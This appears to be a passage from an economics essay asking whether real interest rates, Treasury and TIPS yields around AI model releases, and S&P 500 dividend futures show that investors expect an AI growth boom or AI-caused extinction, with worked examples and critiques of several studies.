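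The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war, but accounts of the evidence conflict. The post reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. The paper, drawing on the same literature, reports that surveys and US savings figures showed they saved more, though a comparison of 19 rich countries pointed to less saving. Both accounts are brief, and they can't both be fair summaries. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to extinction, since many people expected to survive a nuclear war and so would have had a reason to save for it.

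### What they concluded from low rates in 2023

In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over that year and ended it at 1.6%. To judge how low these yields were, Chow and colleagues put forecasts of AI into the Euler equation and calculated the real interest rate they implied.

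Their starting point was a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which they smoothed into a yearly chance of transformative AI that rises from 2% to 4%. The chances add up to about 63% by 2052. If the technology arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out immediately and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Until then growth is 1.8%. The thirty-year real rate comes out at 5.9%, against 2.8% in a world where transformative AI is impossible. Other forecasts give other increases:

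| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years, and no high chance of it within thirty to fifty. If investors were wrong, anyone who saw the mistake could bet on higher rates or borrow at low ones, though a bet on rates would pay off only if other investors changed their minds before a catastrophe.

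In the post's model, raising the chance that AI would be fatal from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because ten years of 30% growth would make people about fourteen times as rich, and they would then put almost no value on a bond's payment. An investor sure that AI will make everybody rich would therefore demand almost the same yield on a thirty-year bond as an investor sure that it will kill everybody. The rate in this model depends mainly on when people expect AI to transform the world, and hardly at all on which of these outcomes they expect.

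### Real rates in 2026

Some of the increase in rates came before the post appeared. The thirty-year real yield rose by two percentage points during 2022, returning to about its level before the pandemic. Chow and colleagues thought that high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy explained this much better than changed beliefs about AI. Payments on these bonds keep pace with inflation, so inflation doesn't raise their yields directly. But a central bank that fights inflation raises short-term real rates, and investors may ask for more compensation for holding long bonds.

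*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, August 2026) reports that many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The paper's own measures use the prices of TIPS and ordinary Treasuries to estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead, after removing the extra yield they want for the risk of holding long bonds.

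A one-point rise is small by the standards of the 2023 model. If all of it came from AI, the table would imply a roughly one-in-five chance of transformative AI by 2043. This is a loose comparison of a short-term rate expected some years ahead with a thirty-year yield, and one in five is an upper estimate only if nothing else was pushing rates down at the same time. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not yet show in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

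Government borrowing is a rival explanation for higher real rates. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in 2024 that large deficits would raise the natural rate, because the government competes with other borrowers for savings. AI companies also compete for those savings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice as much for 2026. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in an opinion piece that such spending would raise real rates for a considerable time, after four decades of mostly falling rates.

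Heavy investment would raise rates even if households did not expect to become much richer or to die in a catastrophe. In practice, this effect is hard to separate from the growth effect, since firms build data centres because they expect growth. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2026 that AI would raise the natural rate through both effects, because firms would borrow more and households that expected higher wages would save less.

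Others expect AI to lower rates. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks it will make goods cheaper to produce and hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond fund manager PIMCO, suggests that in the medium term AI may make people save more as a precaution and improve the outlook for government finances, both of which would reduce rates.

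Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate over three-day windows around each type of event to see which kind of news had moved it. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, but they chose the events generously, so the true share is probably smaller. Their estimates of the rate fell around AI news and trended modestly downward around Federal Reserve meetings. They call the rise a puzzle. But this method can only detect news that investors react to at once. If investors gradually came to believe in AI or to fear it, the rate would have moved on days outside the windows.

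### Planning for the worlds one survives

One reader of the 2023 post objected that people do not, and should not, behave as the extinction half requires. Card players who are losing often plan as if the one card that could save them will come next, because otherwise their choice won't matter. On this view, people should likewise plan for humanity's survival, since nothing they save or spend will matter otherwise.

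In his example, Alice and Bob both see a 50% chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she'll hand over the day after tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of never having to hand it over, so her expected cost is $750,000 and she seems to gain $250,000. But if the world ends, the million will do her no good, and if it doesn't, she'll have lost $500,000, so by this count she loses $250,000 on average.

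The two calculations differ in whether Alice can enjoy the money today. The second is correct if she can't enjoy any of the million before tomorrow. Card players are in that position because they win nothing until the game ends, but most people enjoy what they spend in the years before a possible catastrophe, whether or not it comes. A million dollars is too much to spend well in a day, but if Alice borrowed only $100 for a better dinner, she would be right to agree to repay $150, or anything up to $200.

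Another reader replied with a more realistic example. Alice has $5 million, earns no interest, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for fifty years. Her utility in each year is the logarithm (to base 10) of her spending divided by $100, so $100,000 gives her 3 units. She learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If she keeps to her plan, her expected utility is 0.5 × 3 × 50 + 0.5 × 3 × 5 = 82.5.

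Every year after the fifth now has only a 50% chance of happening, so the best plan is to spend half as much in each later year as in each of the first five. If she spends x in each later year and 2x in each early one, then 5 × 2x + 45 × x = $5 million, so x is about $91,000.

| Plan | Yearly spending in years 1–5 | Yearly spending afterwards | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the danger | $100,000 | $100,000 | 82.5 |
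| Spend lavishly while it lasts | $550,000 | $50,000 | 79.4 |
| Best plan | $182,000 | $91,000 | 82.9 |

So her best response is to raise her early spending by 82%, but she gains very little from it. The difference between 82.5 and 82.9 is hard to interpret by itself, because the level depends on where the reader set zero. In money terms, the best plan is as good for her as ignoring the danger and having 3% more to spend each year. If she had to pay a fee to rearrange her savings, or simply disliked thinking about the end of the world, she might reasonably do nothing. Lavish spending is worse for her than doing nothing, which is why the image of people partying before doomsday seems unconvincing.

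For the interest rate, however, how much people try to change their spending matters more than how much they gain by changing it. There aren't enough goods for everyone in an economy to raise their spending by 82% at once, so the rate has to rise until they no longer want to. Alice has a 50% chance of using money she saves from before the danger until after it, so she would be content to spend $100,000 every year only if that money doubled. This adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to the yield on a thirty-year bond, and about 15 to the yield on a bond that matures just after the fifth year.

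People who dislike uneven spending more than Alice does would respond less. With a γ of 2, the best plan is to spend about $136,000 a year at first and $96,000 afterwards. But they would need the same doubling to keep their spending level, because they are more reluctant to shift it in either direction, earlier or later. This is why h in the Ramsey rule isn't multiplied by γ.

The objection is therefore wrong about what careful savers would want, but it may still be right about interest rates. Suppose half of all savers follow the best plan and the other half ignore the danger, which costs them only 3% of their spending. If total spending in each year is fixed and everyone starts equally rich, money carried across the danger has to grow by only about 48%, instead of doubling. If nobody responds, the rate doesn't change even if everybody believes in the danger, so a low rate doesn't rule out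 widespread fear. Professional investors could push the rate up to where it would be if everyone responded, but it is uncertain whether they could do so profitably.

### When growth doesn't raise rates

The growth half of the argument faces different objections, because in some models people expect a boom and interest rates stay put or fall. Caleb Maresca of New York University wrote one of these models in 2026. He assumes that people differ in what they own and that AI can automate most human work. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, AI shifts wealth towards those who hold shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds don't share in those gains, and their wages may lose value. They expect to be poorer, so they save more, and the safe rate falls even though the economy as a whole is growing faster.

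The effect can be large. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields on bonds of all maturities fall slightly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this in their post. They accepted that inequality would dampen a boom's effect on rates, but argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the expectations of the rich would dominate. They added that the whole economy could hardly grow by 30% without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca's result depends on the rich leaving safe bonds to others. Much of the disagreement depends on how well that describes the market for US government debt, which is an empirical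 question.

The direction of the effect also depends on how the gains from AI are distributed. An earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that each household will control a share of AI labour in proportion to its wealth on the day the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth by that day, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before the technology exists, compared with about 3% without the competition. Maresca thus found opposite effects on interest rates under two plausible assumptions about who would own what.

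New goods are another reason to doubt the growth half. The Ramsey rule assumes that richer people value an extra unit of spending less, which is reasonable if they can only buy more of the same things. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In a 2023 paper that Chow and colleagues discuss, Philip Trammell shows that if new products keep appearing, an extra unit of spending can stay just as valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects AI to bring an expensive treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life has a good reason to save for it.

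Neither objection undermines the claim that a chance of extinction raises the real rate. In Maresca's model, the people who hold safe bonds may expect to be poorer in a boom, but a chance of extinction would still make them less willing to lend, because they would not be alive to be repaid if it happened. New goods would be of no use to them then either, and Chow and colleagues say explicitly that real rates would still rise with the risk of extinction in Trammell's case. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, a boom that lifted everyone equally would not change the rate, but a chance of extinction would still raise it.

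In the first section's example, a 30% chance of doom raised the bond's yield from 1.38% to 4.94%. If new goods keep the discount factor in the boom at 1 instead of 0.1, the bond costs 1 without doom and 0.70 with it, so doom raises the yield from zero to 3.57%. If economists could be sure that new goods had this effect and that people were not impatient, they could read the hazard rate directly from the real rate.

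In the Ramsey rule, expecting an AI boom and expecting extinction both raise the interest rate, so a low rate is evidence against both. If a boom lowers the rate, as in Maresca's model, the two effects can cancel. Adding a hazard rate of 3% a year to his safe rate of near zero gives about 3%, which looks like the rate in an ordinary economy where nobody expects anything unusual.

### Separating the parts

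The real rate gives only the total of the terms in the Ramsey rule, less Cochrane's deduction for uncertainty. Growth forecasts give some idea of expected growth, but surveys and experiments give widely differing values for γ, and nobody observes δ. The estimate of h is what remains after accounting for the other terms, so it contains the errors in all of them.

Those errors are large compared with any likely effect of the risk of catastrophe. In the survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. If such AI were certain to arrive and the whole 10% risk fell within thirty years, that risk would raise a thirty-year real yield by about 0.35 percentage points. Without any AI in it, their model gave a yield of 2.8% for the end of 2022, when the actual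 yield was 1.6%. That gap of 1.2 points is as large as the effect of a 30% chance of catastrophe over thirty years.

Chow and colleagues know that the simple model predicts too high a level for real rates, so they recommend comparing its predictions across scenarios instead. That works for a shock as big as 30% growth within ten years, which would outweigh other influences on rates. It works much less well for a moderate chance of extinction. Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain a one-percentage-point rise in the natural rate. If it applied over thirty years, that rise could reflect a 26% chance of extinction, but it could also be due to deficits.

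The real rate is an unreliable upper limit on the hazard rate. The limit holds if people don't care more about the future than the present, don't expect to get poorer, and nothing else lowers the rate. A real yield of 1.6% over thirty years would then rule out a chance of doom above 38%. But the British bond sold in 2021 had a real yield of −2.4%, which would imply a negative hazard rate. Something was lowering that yield by at least 2.4 percentage points a year. An equally strong effect could offset a hazard rate of 2.4% a year, which amounts to a 70% chance of doom over fifty years.

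## Treasury bonds around the release of AI models

Changes in real interest rates over a few weeks are easier to interpret than their level, because people rarely become much more patient within a month. If long-term yields keep moving when news about AI arrives, changed beliefs about AI are a plausible cause. Andrews and Farboodi used this idea to study US government bonds around the release of new AI models. Their study is the only direct attempt to separate investors' beliefs about whether the world will survive from their beliefs about what it will be like if it does.

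Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of the evidence. In the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), they concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, to fear extinction less, or both. By September 2025 they had given the paper its present title, which asks whether markets believe in transformative AI, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered "No". In the July 2026 version, they use more releases and conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. Yields fell around the releases in every version, but the interpretation of the fall changed.

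### Thirty releases

The study covers 31 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four companies that most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard between 2023 and 2025. The models range from GPT-3.5, released with ChatGPT in November 2022, to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because the bonds' payments have no direct connection with AI. A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits, but a change in the price of a safe bond mostly reflects the stochastic discount factor.

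For each release, they followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before it to 30 trading days after, then repeated this with 15 days on each side. They started before the release because outsiders often see a model early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap. They used a regression that counts a trading day in every window it falls in and estimates the typical change in yields on each day relative to a release. Adding up those daily changes gives the total movement.

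Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often chance alone would produce such movements. They used two main tests:

- **Permutation test.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and compared the movements around them with the movements around the real dates. This test assumes that companies might as well have picked their release dates at random within a year.
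- **Time-shift test.** They kept the real dates but slid the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies that hurry out a model because a rival has just released one, but it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs plenty of data after the last release, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

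A release can also disappoint, so they separated good news from bad using forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, of when somebody will announce the first general AI system. The system must pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. In the 15 trading days on either side of each release, the median forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases ("faster" releases) and later for the other 13 ("slower" releases).

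### Falling yields

Treasury yields fell around the releases, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was clearest at longer maturities. For bonds of ten to twenty years and the 15-day window, the permutation test gave p-values below 0.005 for ordinary Treasuries and about 0.01 for TIPS. (A p-value is the probability of a movement at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect.) With the 30-day window, the p-values rose to 0.04 for Treasuries and 0.08 or 0.09 for TIPS. The time-shift test gave p-values of 0.03 to 0.07 for the shorter window and at least 0.15 for the longer one.

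Anyone who tests many bonds will find some low p-values by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculated a single value for each test and window that accounts for the number of bonds.

| Corrected p-value | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
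| 13 slower releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction accounts for testing several bonds but not for choosing between two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller of the two p-values corrects for that choice. For all releases, this gives 0.078 with the permutation test and 0.16 with the time-shift test, which is suggestive at best. For the faster releases, it gives 0.014 and 0.06, which is better evidence. Over the 15-day window, yields also fell most around the releases that brought the forecast date forward most, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, but this link disappears over 30 days.

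The results hold up in several checks. One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have distorted the average by itself. But yields still fall around the faster releases when any one, two or three dates are left out, although the fall is no longer statistically significant in some of the smaller samples. The fall also remains significant at long maturities with controls for economic surprises, share price volatility and the tone of the news, and in a comparison with dates of central bank meetings or Treasury auctions. Adding releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which release their models openly, brings the number of dates to 44 and weakens the result.

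The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when few people outside the companies would have used the model. Some investors may have heard about it, but a prediction market on GPT-5's release date moved only four days before the release. If the news did not leak that early, part of the fall must have another cause, perhaps a link between release dates and bond markets that none of the checks detected.

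It is also odd that yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 around the faster ones. Almost all of the difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was above 95% and could hardly rise.

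### The ratio test, step by step

Yields could have fallen because investors saw less chance of doom or of unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi used the price ratio from the first section to check whether such changes in belief could fully explain the fall.

Suppose two bonds each make a single payment in twenty years. The ordinary Treasury pays one dollar, and the TIPS pays one dollar adjusted for inflation. If they yield 4.5% and 2%, their prices are 1.045⁻²⁰ = 0.415 and 1.02⁻²⁰ = 0.673, and the ratio of the two prices is 0.616.

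Suppose investors add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of doom, and the relative odds of the other outcomes stay the same. The chance of surviving twenty years falls by about 2%, so both bonds become 2% cheaper, both yields rise by about 0.1 points, and the ratio stays at 0.616. If investors instead expect inflation to be 0.1 points lower each year, the price of the TIPS stays the same, the Treasury's yield falls to 4.4%, and the ratio rises to 0.628. A change in the ratio is therefore evidence that something other than the chance of doom or plenty has changed.

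Andrews and Farboodi ran their regression on this ratio for maturities from 2 to 20 years, using the 30-day window and all 30 releases. The ratio barely changed at short maturities but rose at longer ones, meaning that ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS. The rise was statistically significant from nine years onwards, and its significance increased with maturity.

They "strongly reject" the idea that changes in the chance of doom or plenty explain everything, but they call the rise itself "marginally significant". "Marginally significant" seems closer to the evidence. The ratio test used the longer window, in which the fall in yields was not significant after correction. The test's thresholds also apply to one maturity at a time, and neighbouring maturities are not independent, because the yields come from a smooth curve that the Federal Reserve fits to bond prices.

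Even if a test clearly rejected the hypothesis that doom was the only cause, doom could still explain much of the fall in yields. Suppose that less fear of doom lowered the yields on TIPS and ordinary Treasuries by ten basis points each, and lower expected inflation lowered the ordinary Treasury yield by another five. The ratio would rise, and a researcher would be right to reject the hypothesis. But less fear of doom would still account for the whole fall in the TIPS yield and two thirds of the fall in the ordinary Treasury yield. TIPS yields did fall around the releases, and lower expected inflation does not directly explain that.

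A constant ratio would not have shown that doom was the cause either. The ratio would also stay constant if investors expected everyone to be richer by the same proportion in every scenario in which people survive, or if they expected a system failure in which the government stopped paying both bonds. In practice, the test mainly detects changes in expected inflation.

The price of a Treasury relative to a TIPS can also react to news about doom alone if the risk comes mostly from particular futures. For example, investors might see a 60% chance of an ordinary world, where a dollar will buy only 60 cents' worth of today's goods, a 20% chance of an AI boom, and a 20% chance of doom. The boom doubles consumption and holds down prices, so a dollar buys 90 cents' worth. With logarithmic utility, the TIPS costs 0.70 and the Treasury 0.45, a ratio of 0.643. If investors decide that AI is safer,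 and the chance of doom falls to 10% while the chance of a boom rises to 30%, the prices become 0.75 and 0.495 and the ratio 0.66. Both yields fall and the Treasury's price rises relative to that of the TIPS, as happened around the releases, though the only news was that people were more likely to survive.

### Inflation and ease of trading

Falling inflation expectations are the obvious explanation for the rising ratio, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest that long-run expectations may have fallen around the releases. But the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields narrowed at every maturity around the slower releases, when real yields barely moved, and only at long maturities around the faster ones. The ratio therefore rose partly because of releases that seem to have had no effect on real yields, which makes it less useful for explaining why real yields fell around the others.

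The ratio can also move without any change in expected inflation. Investors accept a lower yield on ordinary Treasuries because these are easier to sell and borrow against than TIPS. *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a measure of this advantage that compares Treasuries with equivalent investments constructed from TIPS and inflation contracts. It typically ranges from 10 to 40 basis points. A rise of five basis points would increase the ratio for a twenty-year bond by about 1%, whatever investors thought about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in Treasuries around the releases, but this is only indirect evidence that the advantage stayed the same, since it can change without more trading.

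### Could investors have been that afraid?

Andrews and Farboodi also estimated how large a change in beliefs would explain the fall in yields. They used TIPS to calculate the interest rate that investors demand today for lending between ten years from now and some later date, up to twenty years ahead. In their model, a higher chance of doom or plenty raises that rate by about the same amount whatever the later date, and so does faster expected growth. Uncertainty about growth lowers it, and by more the later the date. They could therefore separate the effect of uncertainty from the other two effects.

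Around the average release, this future rate fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. Only 1.3% of the random sets of dates showed a larger fall. The fall was about the same for every later date, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. If the whole fall came from growth, and γ is 2, investors reduced their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points per release. If it all came from doom or plenty, they reduced the yearly chance of an event that would make prices irrelevant by 0.098 points per release. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.47 points of yearly growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk.

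If investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or unlimited plenty fell by 2.93 percentage points, it must have been at least 2.93% in November 2022. That would mean at least a 26% chance of either outcome between ten and twenty years ahead, assuming the world got through the first ten. If the same rate applied from the start, the chance over twenty years would be 45%. Unless their estimate started higher, investors would also have had to see no chance of either outcome by the end of 2025.

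A yearly risk of 2.93% is hard to believe. Even before adding anything for impatience or growth, it would push the thirty-year real yield above the 1.6% at which it ended 2022, so something else would have had to lower the yield by at least 1.3 points. The growth version is little more plausible, since 1.47 points is most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume without AI.

But these totals are probably too high. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes add up to 1,800 changes, while the study spans only a little over 800 trading days, so the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used simple averages for this estimate, without the regression that allows for overlap, so multiplying by 30 counts an average day's movement more than twice. Even if the total were half as large, investors must have initially seen at least a 14% chance of doom or plenty over the second decade.

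The fall in yields is also hard to explain, because it came mainly around releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer, which one would expect to raise the chance of both doom and plenty. Capable models that behaved well might have reassured investors, but only if they repeatedly behaved better than investors expected. Investors should already have priced in any good behavior they saw coming.

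### Other reasons for yields to fall

Andrews and Farboodi think the size of these estimates is a good reason to look at other models. Maresca's model, in which holders of safe bonds don't share in the gains from AI, predicts falling yields even if everyone is certain to survive. AI could also cause a savings glut by making the rich richer, since they save more of their income than other people do. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) describes an economy in which AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, which lowers the interest rate over time. Good news about AI would then lower long-term yields even if most people expected to be better off.

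The timing in Caballero's model does not fit the data well. Caballero finds that optimism about AI first raises the real rate, because investors must postpone consumption to pay for new capital, and lowers it only once the capital is in place. Short-term real yields should then rise after good news, or at least fall less than long-term ones. But around the faster releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities.

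Yields could also fall, as in Barro's model, because a capable new AI model made investors more afraid of a disaster that would leave them alive but poor.

Another explanation concerns the government's finances. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that holders of government debt gain when the economy grows faster. Tax revenue rises with income, but much government spending does not. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that lowering productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points each year for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, making it easier for the government to service its debt.

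By their calculation, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, which totals about $32 trillion, and would lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully accounted for it. (Another calculation in the same post gives 101 basis points.) They found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 AI releases. At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, each release would have had to raise expected growth by only 0.013 points a year to produce that fall. This is a much smaller change in expectations than Andrews and Farboodi's model requires, and it is in the direction one would expect from good news about AI.

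The fiscal explanation depends on investors seeing Treasuries as risky. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that they do, because the bonds sell off after bad fiscal news and investors pay less for the bonds' safety than they used to. The explanation also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

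Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of safer government debt in the five-year premium for insurance against a US default, and found no clear pattern around the releases. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because insurance that pays only on default would miss most of the changes that Kung, Lustig and Paron identify. They attribute 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller reward for the risk of holding long bonds, and 17 to the convenience of Treasuries. The ratio test found that Treasury prices rose relative to TIPS prices, but lower expected inflation and greater convenience would also cause that, without anyone changing their mind about doom.

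AI companies' borrowing to build data centres should have worked against all of these. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed (2026), a regional Federal Reserve bank, reported Wall Street estimates of about $300 billion in AI-related borrowing by highly rated companies that year. It put the resulting supply of long-term debt at up to an eighth of what the Treasury would add. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts partly blamed this spending in May, when the thirty-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007. That rise came after the last model release in the study, so it doesn't contradict the earlier falls, but it shows that AI news can also push yields up.

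### Open and closed models

A different list of releases gives a different result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Companies kept 24 of them closed, so customers could use them only through the company's own services. The other 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. They include models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some from Google and OpenAI.

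| Change in yield, from 15 trading days before release to 15 after | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year Treasury | +12.8 basis points (p = 0.06) | −17.6 (p = 0.01) | 30.4 (p < 0.01) |
| Thirty-year TIPS | +6.8 (p = 0.17) | −9.6 (p = 0.05) | 16.4 (p = 0.02) |

Björkegren found that yields fell around closed releases, as in Andrews and Farboodi's study, but rose around open ones. The average change was close to zero when he pooled the two kinds. The evidence that yields rose after open releases is weaker than the evidence that the two groups differ. His p-values are also slightly too low, because in his own checks the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 or 92% of the time.

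The gap between open and closed releases is almost twice as large for Treasuries as for TIPS, so nearly half of the Treasury gap appears to come from expected inflation or the convenience of Treasuries. If the rest came from beliefs about doom, investors must have thought that closed releases made the world safer and open ones more dangerous. Some people who worry about AI hold this view, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it. But Björkegren found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back. This is hard to explain by fear of extinction, which should depend on what a model can do as well as on its licence.

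He suggests a more ordinary possibility, that open models let many kinds of firms build their own AI systems and those firms may borrow to pay for them, which would push yields up. He also allows that release dates may just happen to coincide with other market movements. His list includes small updates such as Google's Gemma 1.1, which seem unlikely to have changed bond investors' views of economic growth or human survival.

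## AI company shares and dividend futures

Government bonds suited Andrews and Farboodi because their payments don't depend on AI. Most people look instead at share prices to judge what investors think of AI, especially the shares of companies such as Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI developers use. High prices for these shares suggest that investors expect AI to bring fast growth. But investors can profit from that growth only if they survive, and share prices combine their expectations for that case with interest rates, fear of catastrophe and guesses about who will own the gains. Dividend futures, contracts that set a price today for the dividends of a future year, remove some of these complications.

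### One year's dividends at a time

In 2015, the exchange operator CME Group launched futures on the yearly dividends of the S&P 500. The final value of each contract is the total that companies in the index pay out in one year, measured in index points worth $250 each. If a buyer agrees to pay 82.1 points for the dividends of 2030 and the companies pay 90, the buyer gains 7.9 points, or $1,975.

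Apart from a deposit, neither side pays anything at the start, so the dividends and the fixed price must be worth the same today. If D is the dividend total and F the futures price, then E(m · D) = F · E(m), and therefore

F = E(m · D) / E(m).

E(m · D) is the price today of that year's dividends, and E(m) is the price of a bond that pays one dollar on the same date. The futures price is the ratio of the two, like the price ratios in the first section, so the probability of doom cancels. The probability of a system failure also cancels, because neither side would pay.

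In the first section's example, the share cost 1.31 times as much as the bond, so a future on the share's payment would cost 1.31. This is much lower than the average payment given survival, 3.71, because the futures price gives little weight to the boom. Anyone who reads the price as a forecast will underestimate growth, even if they account for doom correctly.

### Dividend futures prices in 2026

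CME Group's *Daily Information Bulletin* (2026) lists the official closing prices for 6 February.

| Dividends paid in | Futures price (index points) | Contracts outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 81.85 | 122,057 |
| 2027 | 82.05 | 81,270 |
| 2029 | 82.10 | 23,508 |
| 2031 | 82.05 | 5,954 |
| 2033 | 82.75 | 2,384 |
| 2035 | 83.25 | 30 |

The price for 2035 is only 1.7% above the price for 2026, which implies growth of about 0.2% a year. If consumer prices rise by 2% a year, the 2035 dividends would buy about 15% less than those of 2026. Taken at face value, these prices imply that investors expected neither an AI boom in dividends nor ordinary growth within ten years.

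One reason not to take the prices at face value is that nobody traded the contracts for 2031 or later that day, so their closing prices didn't come from actual trades. Such prices can be odd. Futures on the dividends of the Nasdaq-100, an index with more technology companies, rise from 168.40 for 2026 to 182.70 for 2031, or 1.6% a year, but the price for 2030 dips to 172, and only three of those contracts were outstanding.

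Dividend futures have also usually been priced below the dividends that companies later paid. CME Group's *Why Are Investors Ebullient About Equities but Dour Over Dividends* compares the average futures price in the last quarter of each year with those dividends. For the S&P 500, payouts exceeded the futures price in every year except 2020, when the pandemic cut dividends. Investors may want a discount for bearing the risk that dividends fall in a recession. CME also suggests that banks hedging the complex investment products they sell to clients may push prices down, whatever the banks expect. CME earns money from these contracts and presents the discount as an opportunity, but anyone can check the comparison. CME Group's *Equities Lackluster Dividends for the Next Decade* described near-zero growth in the futures prices in 2024, so the flat curve of 2026 did not reflect a new judgment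 by investors about AI.

Dividends also depend on how much cash companies choose to pay out. In May 2026 Nvidia raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share. According to CME Group's *Innovations in Managing US Dividend Exposures*, S&P 500 dividend futures rose by 2% to 4% for every available year. The increase in Nvidia's dividend reflected a change in how it used its profits, not a 25-fold rise in them. Just under a fifth of S&P 500 companies pay no dividend, and a company that prefers to buy back its own shares or build data centres could profit greatly from AI for years without raising the dividends these contracts track.

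The 2031 contract fell to 77.50 in March but had risen to 88.85 by 1 June, according to Barchart's *S&P 500 Dividend Dec '31 (T2Z31)*. That was still below the 90.5 points that S&P Global analysts forecast for 2027.

The low weight on booms matters most for AI. Suppose investors see a 10% chance, given survival, that by 2035 AI will have multiplied both consumption and dividends by ten. This almost doubles the dividends they expect on average, but with logarithmic utility it raises the futures price by only 10%, or about one percentage point of growth a year. If γ is 2, it raises the price by 1%, which is too little to detect, and even a 50% chance of such a boom would raise the price by only 9%. The flat curve is therefore decent evidence that investors did not expect an ordinary, widely shared rise in dividends, but weak evidence that they saw no chance of an enormous one.

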